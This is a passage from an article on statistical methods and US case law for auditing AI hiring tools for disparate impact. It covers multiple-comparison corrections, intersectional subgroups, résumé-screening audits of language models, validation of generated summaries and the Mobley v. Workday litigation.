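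A standard manual on scientific evidence for federal judges also addresses this problem. In its statistics chapter, *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, Kaye and Stern (2025) warn that making enough comparisons almost guarantees some statistically significant findings. They say false discovery methods are increasingly popular but know of no general solution, particularly when an analyst has tried and rejected several statistical models. They want researchers to disclose their comparisons and advise courts not to be too impressed by claims of significance.

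### Who defines the family?

The case for correction is that a defendant should not have to justify a practice because of a chance result. A plaintiff who tests 36 comparisons and sues over the smallest p-value has had 36 opportunities to find a chance result. Without correction, almost any employer that uses a language model could face such a claim.

The argument against correction is that it can hide a real gap, and that a developer can make this more likely by adding irrelevant tests. If a real gap averages three standard errors, a single test has about an 85 per cent chance of detecting it. With a Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to about 42 per cent for 36 tests and about 25 per cent for 200. A developer could reach 200 by testing requests for recipes and travel plans along with job applications, then report that no gap was significant after correction.

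More data can offset much of this loss. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given gap, an auditor running 36 tests needs only about twice as many independent outputs per comparison as an auditor running one, and an auditor running 200 needs about 2.6 times as many. An auditor can usually afford to collect these extra outputs from a language model, whereas Campion could not increase the number of dismissals. Adding tests therefore helps a developer most when it also controls the sample size.

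Both sides can abuse the Benjamini-Hochberg correction by adding tests. Irrelevant tests with no gap lower the limits, while tests with obvious gaps raise them. If someone added nine comparisons with obvious gaps to the fourteen race tests by Gao and colleagues, Gemini's limit would rise to 19 ÷ 23 × 0.05, or about 0.0413. Its p-value of 0.041 would then be significant, even though its results had not changed.

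An honest choice of which tests to group as a family can also change a result. Black names had a small advantage in Vohra and Ravikiran's lending ratings, and the published interval implies a p-value of about 0.002. That is above 0.0014, the limit for the smallest p-value when all 36 tests are corrected together. If they had treated the twelve lending tests as a separate family, the limit would have been 0.0042 and the gap would have been significant. Their plan to correct all 36 together was reasonable for a study of whether the same effect appeared in several fields, but a bank regulator would have had good reason to consider lending alone.

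In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that much of this correction is unnecessary. Researchers need to correct if they conclude that at least one of several gaps exists, because any one false alarm would produce that conclusion. They don't need to if they make a separate claim about each gap, because running other tests leaves each test's error rate at 5 per cent. According to Rubin, this is true even of millions of separate claims, and correcting them only makes real effects harder to detect.

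This argument suits an employer that uses only Grok and wants to know whether Grok's answers depend on race. Gao and colleagues' results for thirteen other models have no bearing on that question, so the employer can reasonably use the uncorrected p-value of 0.019. The argument is less convincing when someone chooses the claim after seeing the results. If a model has no real gaps, every gap the auditor reports is false, even though each of 36 tests has only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A court hears about the reported gaps, so it needs to know how many tests the auditor ran.

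The family of comparisons should therefore depend on the claim. If a plaintiff challenges an employer's use of a model to screen nurses, the family should contain the comparisons that could have led to that claim, including unsuccessful ones that the plaintiff's experts ran. It should leave out the developer's unrelated tests, such as those on recipes. Neither the developer nor the plaintiff should define the family alone, since a large one favors the developer and a small one favors the plaintiff. A regulator could set standard families for common uses such as hiring. If no standard family exists, the auditor should publish one before collecting data, and a court can decide whether it was sensible.

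That works only if each side discloses the tests it ran. Kaye and Stern cite an expert panel's view that a lawyer should not consult a series of experts and hide the earlier ones from the expert who testifies. The same principle would bar a developer from d-hacking by commissioning several audits and publishing only the most favorable one.

A developer that wants to show its model is fair should face a different test. Finding no significant gaps after correction proves little, because correction makes gaps harder to detect. To claim that all 36 gaps are below two percentage points, the developer should have to pass an equivalence test for each one. These tests need no correction. If any gap is too large, the test for that gap has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing it, so the developer has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The developer would also have no reason to add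 irrelevant comparisons, because each would be another test to pass.

### Error rates for screening and liability

The right error rate depends on what happens after a false alarm. When a developer screens a model before release, a false alarm usually takes some staff time and another round of tests. A missed disparity could affect thousands of applicants, so a false discovery rate of 10 per cent seems acceptable at this stage.

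Cherian and Candès (2023) use that rate for a similar reason in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people divided into 58 groups by race, gender and age. They flagged groups in which the software wrongly labelled people high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average. They consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate of fairness, so they hold certificates to a stricter standard, under which all the published bounds must be correct at once.

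A false discovery rate is a poor fit for a liability finding because it describes the average over all the flags, and a plaintiff usually sues over one or two. If nine flagged gaps are unmistakable and the tenth is borderline, the list may meet a 10 per cent standard even though the tenth is much more likely than that to be a false positive. A plaintiff who picked a gap from a long list should have to show that it survives a correction such as Bonferroni or appears again in new data, but an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level should be enough if the plaintiff named the gap in advance. A stricter test in that case would be hard to justify at the prima facie stage, where a significant gap only obliges the employer to explain the practice.

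### Designs that need less correction

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to name one primary test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and treat everything else as secondary. They also kept five later extensions out of the family of 36. A single primary test needs no correction, but it can't detect a gap anywhere else, and a developer could choose one it expects the model to pass. An outside auditor or the employer should therefore choose the test, based on how the employer uses the model.

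A joint test of the largest gap can show, with a single p-value, whether a model treats any group differently. Suppose an auditor has submitted the same résumés under names from eight groups. A computer randomly shuffles each résumé's eight answers among the groups, then recalculates the groups' acceptance rates and records the difference between the highest and the lowest. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share in which this difference is at least as large as the real one. If names have no effect, the test gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, however many groups there are. A significant result shows that the model treats at least some groups differently, but the auditor needs further analysis to establish which.

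The method that Cherian and Candès use for certificates bounds every group's gap from a target, such as the average error rate. It redraws the audit data many times with a bootstrap, each time recording the largest change in any group's gap after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these changes sets the margin of error around every group's gap. Because the margin allows for the group whose gap changes most, all the bounds hold at once about 95 per cent of the time in large samples.

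In one demonstration with artificial data, this method produced bounds for 1,275 overlapping groups at once. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, which would have counted each group as a separate test, it accounts for the overlap. A developer who added near-copies of existing groups would therefore widen the margins only slightly, although adding many small, unrelated groups could still widen them.

In its simplest form, the method gives bounds that are too wide to be useful except for the largest groups. The adjustment for size solves much of this problem but widens the bounds for the largest groups. The guarantee assumes independent observations, so an auditor with many replies to each résumé should resample whole résumés instead of single replies.

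Either kind of correction can also be applied to tests of whether a gap exceeds a chosen minimum, rather than whether it differs from zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines such tests with Benjamini-Hochberg and tries them on simulated data, with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups. One of its new tests detected real gaps more often than a standard t-test, especially when outcomes were skewed. Chatbot audits often have skewed outcomes because very bad replies are rare.

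An auditor of a language model can also test every gap without correction, then retest the flagged gaps on new data and keep only those that are significant again in the same direction. If none of 36 gaps is real, the first round will flag 1.8 on average at the 5 per cent level. Each of these has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the second test by luck, so if the tests are independent, the chance that any false alarm passes both rounds is about 4 per cent. The second round needs new résumés and names, not repeated runs of the old ones. The workers in *Karlo* could not have done this, because the company carried out the March 2009 dismissals only once.

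## Intersectional subgroups

A model can shut a group out completely and still pass every test that looks at one trait at a time. Suppose a screening model receives 400 applications, 100 from each combination of race and sex, and accepts only the Black men and the White women:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

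An intersectional subgroup is a group defined by two or more protected traits together, such as Black women. Each subgroup is one cell of the table. The model rejected every Black woman and every White man, yet the adverse-impact ratio is 1 for women against men and 1 for Black against White applicants.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to introduce the term "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. A developer could do it deliberately, but Kearns and colleagues also found milder cases when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common techniques for making models fairer often equalise the single-trait rates but leave substantial gaps between the combined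 groups.

The two effects cancel exactly only because the cells are the same size. If the same model screened 200 White men, 100 White women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women, it would accept 20 per cent of the men and 67 per cent of the women, a gap that a comparison by sex alone would reveal. Audits of language models usually give every group the same number of profiles, so equal and opposite effects can cancel out in their single-trait results.

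### Race and sex together in court

The best-known case in which a court refused to consider a combined group is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div* (1976), from the Eastern District of Missouri. Five Black women alleged that General Motors had hired no Black women at its St. Louis plant before 1964. When the company later laid off its newest workers, the Black women it had hired since 1970 lost their jobs. The seniority rule was neutral on its face. Because the company had employed White women for years, comparing all women with all men would have hidden the rule's effect on Black women.

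The trial court dismissed the sex claim and, in effect, told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim separately. The court said they could sue over race or sex, "but not a combination of both". The judge feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the Eighth Circuit affirmed in part, relying on the legal protection for seniority systems. It did not fully endorse the trial court's reasoning about combined claims.

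Other appeals courts took the opposite view. In the Fifth Circuit's *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a Black woman said her employer had refused to promote her because of her race and sex. The court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or White women. It reasoned that if the law treated all three groups as one protected class, Black women would have no remedy for discrimination aimed only at them.

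The Ninth Circuit followed in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), brought by a woman of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct a law school programme. The trial court had treated the hiring committee's favourable view of an Asian man and a White woman as evidence for the university. The appeals court rejected that inference because neither candidate's treatment showed how the university treated Asian women. *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*, an older law article, counts at least three federal appeals courts that accepted such claims by Black women, and argues that Black men should be able to bring them too.

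In their questions and answers on the 1978 Guidelines, the agencies told employers to compare men with women and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but did not require them to compare combinations such as Black women and White men. They thought a neutral, objective procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That is a reasonable assumption for a typing test, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a language model, which can respond to the combination of race and sex that a name suggests. The agencies also said that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

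*Jefferies* and *Lam* concerned intentional discrimination. The closest rulings on disparate impact are about age. In *Karlo*, the Third Circuit allowed workers over fifty to claim that layoffs disproportionately affected them, although the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects everyone aged forty and over. If an employer favours workers in their forties and dismisses older ones, a comparison of workers over forty with those under forty can show no disparity. The court relied on *Connecticut v. Teal*, in which the Supreme Court held that good treatment of other members of a group does not excuse harm to an individual. Three other appeals courts had already rejected age subgroups in disparate impact cases.

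*Karlo* offers only limited support to a Black woman suing under Title VII. The Third Circuit stressed that age is continuous, whereas courts usually treat race and sex as categories. It also said that a comparison leaving out some of the Black test-takers in *Teal* would probably not have shown an impact because of race. An employer could quote that remark against a claim based on Black women alone. The plaintiff would answer that she is claiming an impact based on race and sex together, and that *Teal* was itself a Title VII case.

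In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020), the Tenth Circuit considered a disparate impact claim by eight women over forty. A casino's new owner had dismissed many employees and then advertised 59 vacancies. The women sued under Title VII, which covers sex but not age. The court reinstated their claim, holding that a policy can discriminate by sex even if it harms only older women. The proper comparison was with older men.

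It is therefore fairly well settled that Title VII covers discrimination based on a combination of race and sex, although the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the question. It is much less clear how to prove a disparate impact on such a combination. The casino's only challenge to the claim was that sex-plus-age claims did not exist, so the Tenth Circuit did not have to decide which statistics would prove one.

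The reference group is also unsettled. Suppose a model accepts 50 per cent of White men, 40 per cent of Black men, 36 per cent of White women and 30 per cent of Black women. The ratio for Black women is 0.75 against Black men, 0.83 against White women and 0.60 against White men. Comparing Black women with Black men follows *Frappied*, but that case involved only one trait that Title VII protects. Here Title VII protects both race and sex, so the comparison with White women is equally justified, and only the comparison with White men reflects both disadvantages. An auditor should publish all four rates.

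### Invented profiles and real applicants

Hiring data often contain too few people in an intersectional subgroup to distinguish a disparity from chance. If 3 per cent of an employer's 1,000 applicants are American Indian and half of those are women, the subgroup has 15 people. If the model accepts 30 per cent of applicants overall but only two of these 15, their acceptance rate is 0.44 times the overall rate. Chance alone would produce a result that low about 13 per cent of the time.

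An auditor of a language model can create as many fictional people in an intersectional subgroup as the test needs. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested both real job applications and altered versions of them. For the real applications, the ratios were close to 1 at a low cut-off and suggested disparities at higher ones, but the estimates were imprecise. The researchers then created eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. With qualifications held constant, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

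But once an employer uses the model on real applicants, the 15 American Indian women are again the only evidence of how the employer's hiring process treats American Indian women.

Using invented profiles also doesn't slow the growth in the number of cells, which is the product of the number of categories for each trait. Five racial groups and two sexes make 10 cells. Adding four age bands makes 40, and adding five religions makes 200. Including every broader group, such as older women of any race or religion, brings the total to 539 groups.

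Some audits avoid the problem by testing each trait separately. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied candidates' sex in one set of experiments and their race in another. However many responses researchers collect, that design can't show whether a model treats Black women differently from Black men.

### What audits of résumé screening found

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, provide the clearest example of race and sex effects that partly cancel. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs in five US states, drawing experience, education and skills at random from real distributions. Each résumé got a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and GPT-3.5 scored it from 0 to 100. After controls for the résumé's contents, the average scores relative to White men were:

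| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 (baseline) | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Taken by race alone, Black candidates scored only 0.074 points below White ones, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level despite the enormous sample. But a Black name cost a man 0.303 points and gained a woman 0.156. The average of those two effects is −0.074, the figure that a race-only audit would have reported. A simple calculation measures how far the effect of race depends on sex:

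interaction = (Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men) = 0.156 − (−0.303) ≈ 0.46

If race had the same effect on both sexes, the interaction would be zero. Here, the interaction is about as large as the overall advantage for women (0.452 points) and six times the average effect of race.

The gaps in average score are small on a 100-point scale, but GPT-3.5 usually gave multiples of five, so a small average difference can mean that a few candidates dropped a whole step. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35 per cent of candidates reached, Black men's chance of passing was 1.4 percentage points lower than White men's, while Black women's was 1.7 points higher than White men's and White women's was 1.4 points higher. If the four groups were equally large, the ratio of pass rates would be about 0.98 by race, 0.94 by sex and 0.91 between Black men and Black women. All three ratios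 pass the four-fifths rule, so the study is evidence of a pattern that separate tests by race and sex can hide, rather than of a large disparity.

An and colleagues' 2025 version in *PNAS Nexus* adds GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and finds differences in hiring chances of about 1 to 3 percentage points. Its abstract reports bias against Black men in "many" of the models. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports a penalty in most models in one place and in all five in another, so the weaker claim is safer. All five models are now old, and the study covered only entry-level jobs and simplified résumés.

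An earlier and more widely quoted audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested a different technology, embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The University of Washington, where Wilson and Caliskan worked, reported that three such models favoured White names 85 per cent of the time and women's names 11 per cent of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These figures show how often a group came out ahead, but not by how much, so auditors cannot convert them into adverse-impact ratios. An and colleagues found the reverse of this preference for men, although Black men did badly in both studies.

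Ratios can keep falling as the groups get smaller. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that one model had almost identical scoring rates for women and men, 68.4 and 68.2 per cent. Its ratio for Black candidates was 0.86, and its ratio for Black men was 0.81 when compared with Asian men, the top subgroup. In two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, the lowest subgroup had a ratio of 0.62, with a margin of 0.084.

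The study attributes such disparities to inherent bias in the models. That conclusion is too strong if candidates in different cells had different qualifications, which a ratio cannot rule out. Dividing the lowest cell by the highest also exaggerates the gap when there are many cells. However, the margin around 0.62 suggests that chance does not fully explain the gap.

Intersectional subgroups sometimes show the same pattern as the overall comparison. In the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected, men had the advantage within each of the six racial and ethnic groups, for every model and recruiter role, and this result held across 48 variations in the analysis. A comparison of all men with all women would therefore have shown the correct direction for every group. Differences between the racial groups were less consistent from model to model and are harder to interpret, because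 each group's résumés mentioned different affiliations. Women and men of the same group shared those affiliations, so they cannot explain the sex gap.

### Testing many cells

With ten race-sex cells, the auditor can test each one, and New York's Local Law 144 already requires ratios for combinations of race and sex. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points around a 50 per cent acceptance rate, the auditor needs about 1,600 independent outputs per cell, or 16,000 in all. With 200 cells, the auditor would need 320,000 outputs, before any correction for the number of tests. That is expensive but possible, since Keita and colleagues planned nearly 1.5 million requests.

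When the cells are small and more data are unavailable, statisticians often use partial pooling. They first predict each cell's rate from its single traits, for example from the general effect of being Black and the general effect of being a woman. They then take a weighted average of that prediction and the cell's own rate:

pooled estimate = *w* × cell's own rate + (1 − *w*) × predicted rate

*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + *s*²)

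Here *s* is the standard error of the cell's own rate, and τ (tau) is how far true cell rates typically differ from the predictions. The analyst estimates τ from all the cells. Suppose a model accepts 4 of 20 Black women, or 20 per cent, the prediction from single traits is 35 per cent, and τ is five percentage points. The cell's own rate gets a weight of 0.24, and the pooled estimate is about 31 per cent. If the model had accepted 400 of 2,000, the weight would be 0.97 and the estimate 20.5 per cent.

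Partial pooling keeps a few chance rejections in a small subgroup from looking like a large disparity. But it moves estimates for small subgroups towards what the single traits predict, so it can hide fairness gerrymandering, which consists of departures from those predictions. A plaintiff could also object that the method uses the treatment of Black men and White women to estimate the treatment of Black women, which resembles the inference the courts rejected in *Jefferies* and *Lam*. Partial pooling suits an employer monitoring real applicants better than an auditor who can generate more profiles to enlarge small subgroups.

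A third approach is to search for the worst-off subgroup. The auditor trains a simple second model to predict the first model's decisions from protected traits alone. If it can do so, the rule it has learned describes a group that the first model accepts unusually often or seldom. Kearns and colleagues measure the seriousness of each group's gap as:

weighted gap = group's share of people × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

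In the opening example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the weighted gap is 0.125. A group with the same 50-point gap that made up 1 per cent of applicants would score 0.005. Weighting by group size keeps the search from focusing on groups of two or three people, but it also gives little importance to the complete exclusion of a small minority. If the applicants are invented, the auditor chose each group's share, and it would be better to take those shares from a real applicant pool.

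Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a learning task that computer scientists believe to be intractable, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Ordinary learning methods nevertheless worked on a US communities crime data set with 18 protected attributes. That experiment defined subgroups by a threshold on a weighted sum of attributes, so they need not match any group that people would recognise. A court would struggle with a plaintiff class defined by such a formula. When an audit has only ten or forty cells, a computer can check them all without a search method.

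### Where to stop dividing

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried that recognizing combined groups would open a Pandora's box, and the objection has some force. An auditor who has separated Black women from Black men has no mathematical reason to stop before reaching Black Catholic women over fifty. With enough divisions, some group will always look badly treated. In the extreme case, which Kearns and colleagues describe, a model that makes any mistakes is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified.

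That extreme case is easy to exclude, because the mistakes define the group. An auditor can define groups only by protected traits and fix the list before seeing any results. This still leaves hundreds of groups, so some courts have limited how many traits can be combined. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington accepted combinations of two traits but no more, fearing that Title VII would splinter. The limit is workable, but the court chose it for convenience. Mistreating older Black women is no less discriminatory because the group combines three traits.

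The employer in *Karlo* argued that plaintiffs would gerrymander age groups until one showed a significant gap. The Third Circuit preferred to rely on ordinary safeguards, replying that judges can check whether a result survives a change in the age limits and whether the expert had reasons for choosing them. It would not have accepted a band such as 50 to 55, which could hide that a policy favoured the oldest workers. It also noted that a disparity alone does not make an employer liable.

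Another of the court's safeguards was that a plaintiff who defines a group too narrowly will not have reliable statistics. An auditor who uses invented profiles doesn't face that limit, and can produce a precise estimate for older Black Catholic women even if none has ever applied. A statistically significant result therefore no longer shows that the group is large enough to matter to a particular employer. The auditor has to show that separately, using records of who applies or could apply.

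A sensible default for a hiring audit is to test every combination of race and sex that appears among likely applicants, and to add a third trait only for a stated reason, such as a complaint or a stereotype specific to a group. In *Frappied*, the court cited a study of 40,000 job applications that found stronger evidence of age discrimination against older women than against older men, which is a good reason to test sex and age together. A developer looking for faults before release can test more combinations, as long as it treats any disparity it finds as tentative until it has tested it on new profiles.

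## Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

A significant gap for a legally recognised group is only the first part of a disparate impact claim. Proving causation, justifying the practice and proposing a less discriminatory alternative are all harder in use (b), where a model writes a summary and a person makes the decision.

Suppose a hospital chain receives 4,000 applications for clerical jobs, half from Black applicants and half from White applicants. Recruitment software it bought sends each résumé to a general language model, with a prompt the vendor wrote, and shows a recruiter a three-sentence summary. Recruiters invite 20 per cent of the White applicants to interview and 14 per cent of the Black applicants. The adverse-impact ratio is 0.70, and the gap is about five standard deviations. A rejected Black applicant sues under Title VII.

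### Naming the practice

The applicant could challenge the model, the prompt, the vendor's whole product or the recruiters' judgment. Her choice determines what she has to prove.

If she names the model, she has to show that a different model with the same prompt would produce a smaller disparity. The hospital chain may reply that it never chose a model and does not know which one the vendor uses. The prompt is easier to examine because it is a few lines of text. Suppose it includes an instruction to mention any gaps in employment, and a larger share of the Black applicants have such gaps. The instruction is neutral on its face and applies to everyone, much like Duke Power's diploma rule. But she probably would not see the prompt until the court ordered the vendor to disclose it.

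A plaintiff can challenge the recruiters' judgment under *Watson*, but that leaves the summaries out of the case. Challenging the entire hiring process is risky because a court allows it only if the elements of the process cannot be separated for analysis. Software is often easier to separate than human judgment, since an expert can rerun the same résumés with one component changed.

Her best choice is probably the hospital chain's use of the summariser as the vendor configured it, since the chain decided to adopt that practice and could drop it. She could add the instruction about employment gaps as a second, narrower practice, in case the evidence points to it.

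### Did the summaries cause the gap?

The hospital chain will answer that its recruiters made every decision. Employers already make this argument about layoffs. In July 2026, 26 former employees sued Meta, alleging that it used AI-powered software that disproportionately selected people with disabilities or medical leave to be laid off. Meta replied that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI", according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (2026).

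Software can affect hiring outcomes even when a human makes the decision, because a recruiter who reads only a summary can act only on what it contains. Records of how often recruiters opened the full résumé would help show how much they relied on the summaries. If they opened it for one application in twenty, they relied on the summaries for nearly all applicants.

An experiment would be better evidence. The applicant's expert could have recruiters judge the same applications, assigning them at random to read either the summary or the full résumé. Suppose the recruiters with full résumés invite 19 per cent of the White applicants and 17 per cent of the Black ones. Then:

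effect of the summaries on the gap = gap with summaries − gap with full résumés = (20 − 14) − (19 − 17) = 4 percentage points

The other two points come from something else, such as the recruiters or differences in qualifications. With 2,000 applicants in each group and separate samples for the two conditions, the four-point effect would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. With 500 in each group, it would be about 1.2, too little to rule out chance. Using the same applications in both conditions should improve precision, but the expert would still need thousands of human judgments. A before-and-after comparison of the chain's own records would cost less, although the jobs and applicants may have changed in the meantime.

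The expert can then test which parts of the product contribute to the gap. If swapping the names on the résumés changes the summaries, the model is responding to the names. If removing the instruction about employment gaps cuts the interview gap from six points to three, that instruction accounts for half of the gap. These effects may overlap, so the expert should also test the changes together.

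### Mobley v. Workday

The vendor may be liable as well as the hospital chain. Zollo and colleagues note that US civil rights law has traditionally focused on the organisation using a system to make decisions, while the EU's AI Act imposes duties on both developers and users. The main American test of vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in Northern California. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes it as the first proposed class action to target AI screening software broadly.

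Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed another basis for liability. Judge Rita Lin found that he had not shown that Workday recruited candidates, so she rejected his argument that it was an employment agency. But she accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent if they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). That ruling came in July 2024 (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

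Lin returned to the reasoning in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). According to the complaint, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones. The employer has set the criterion itself, so the software's supplier would not be liable as the employer's agent.

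The certification order of 16 May 2025 allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as an opt-in collective action. It covers applicants aged 40 and over since 24 September 2020 to whom Workday "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application with a result other than a recommendation to hire, and that Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

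The standard at this stage is low, and the only consequence was that potential members would be notified of the case. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. It objected that employers choose which features to use and that any impact would vary between them. Lin held that such variation is normal in large disparate impact cases and that statistics could still prove the overall effect of a single policy. She identified that policy as Workday's "AI recommendation system".

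*EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the employment law firm Seyfarth, criticises the court for mostly using that phrase without defining it. The criticism has some force. One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Another feature may work quite differently, so a finding about one would not show what the other does. A broad description was enough to send out notices, but the plaintiffs will have to be more specific to prove causation.

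More plaintiffs later joined, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March 2026 Lin dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but HR Dive reports that she gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing reads the order as changing very little.

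The corrected claims survived on 22 June 2026, for reasons Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was a sufficient connection to the state even for applicants who lived elsewhere. Lin also held, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, that an agent is directly liable under the state's law for its own part in regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to establish each employer's liability before Workday's.

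Lin kept the amended disability claim, which alleges that software can infer illness from indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable for screening applicants to its own jobs, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. According to Claims Journal, Workday responded that its AI tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and consider only qualifications.

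According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page, Lin refused in July to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that they cannot, so the largest group of plaintiffs in *Mobley* could still lose on a point unrelated to AI.

The plaintiffs had asked for class action status by September, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday disputes causation. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the great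 majority of those who joined. It also says that the three features in dispute came from two companies, used different training data and were configured by each customer, and that the recruiters made the decisions.

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data did not include it. If that is right, it is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker. People join such a case because employers rejected them, so their accounts cannot show how often older applicants succeeded in either group. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants before and after employers switched a feature on.

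Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software had a disparate impact on anyone.

The case also offers little guidance on generated text, because the disputed features match, rank or retrieve applicants and none of the rulings concerns a written summary. The hospital chain's summariser differs from the spreadsheet because the vendor's prompt and the model determine what the recruiter learns about each person. But a plain summary does not score, sort, rank or screen anyone, so it would probably fall outside the definition Lin used for the age collective. An applicant would have a stronger agency argument if each summary ended with a line such as "not a close match". The company that developed the underlying model is further removed, because it may have no dealings with the employer.

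### Validating free text

If the applicant proves that the summaries caused the gap, the hospital chain has to show that using them is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Guidelines recognise three ways to validate a selection procedure.

Criterion validation compares results on the procedure with a measure of job performance, such as error rates or supervisors' ratings. Content validation shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validation concerns an underlying trait, such as patience. The employer has to show that the procedure measures the trait and that the trait is important for the job, and the Guidelines warn that this takes a series of studies.

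Unlike a typing test, which gives every applicant a score, a summary gives each applicant a different paragraph, so the chain first has to decide what it is validating. For criterion validation, it could have recruiters rate each applicant after reading the summary and then compare the ratings with later performance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2, it would need performance records for about 194 people. It has records only for those it hired, who probably received higher ratings than the rest, and this narrower range of ratings tends to weaken the correlation. Even a good result would validate the summary and the recruiter together, not the summary alone.

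The chain should therefore also test whether ratings based on summaries predict performance as well as ratings based on full résumés. If they do not, the summaries omit useful information.

Content validation is an awkward fit because a summary is a report about the applicant, not a sample of the applicant's work. The nearest equivalent is to check its accuracy. The chain would list the qualifications that the job requires, find them in each résumé and calculate:

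coverage = job-relevant facts in the summary ÷ job-relevant facts in the résumé

The audit would also have to count statements in the summaries that the résumé does not support. Suppose the summaries cover 84 per cent of the job-relevant facts for White applicants and 76 per cent for Black applicants. The chain would struggle to defend that difference as necessary, since the summaries omit more of the relevant qualifications of Black applicants. Equal coverage would be reassuring, but it would not prove that recruiters use the facts sensibly or that the job requires the listed qualifications.

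Descriptions such as "driven" or "a natural leader" need construct validation, because the Guidelines do not accept content validation for traits such as leadership, personality or common sense. A model that calls someone driven after reading two pages of job titles may not have measured any trait, and the chain would be unlikely to be able to show that it had. The simplest solution is to tell the model to leave such descriptions out.

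The chain might argue instead that nobody can read 4,000 résumés and that the summaries save time. This is a legitimate business reason for using summaries, but it does not explain why the chain needs summaries generated with a prompt that draws attention to employment gaps, when other summaries might save just as much time.

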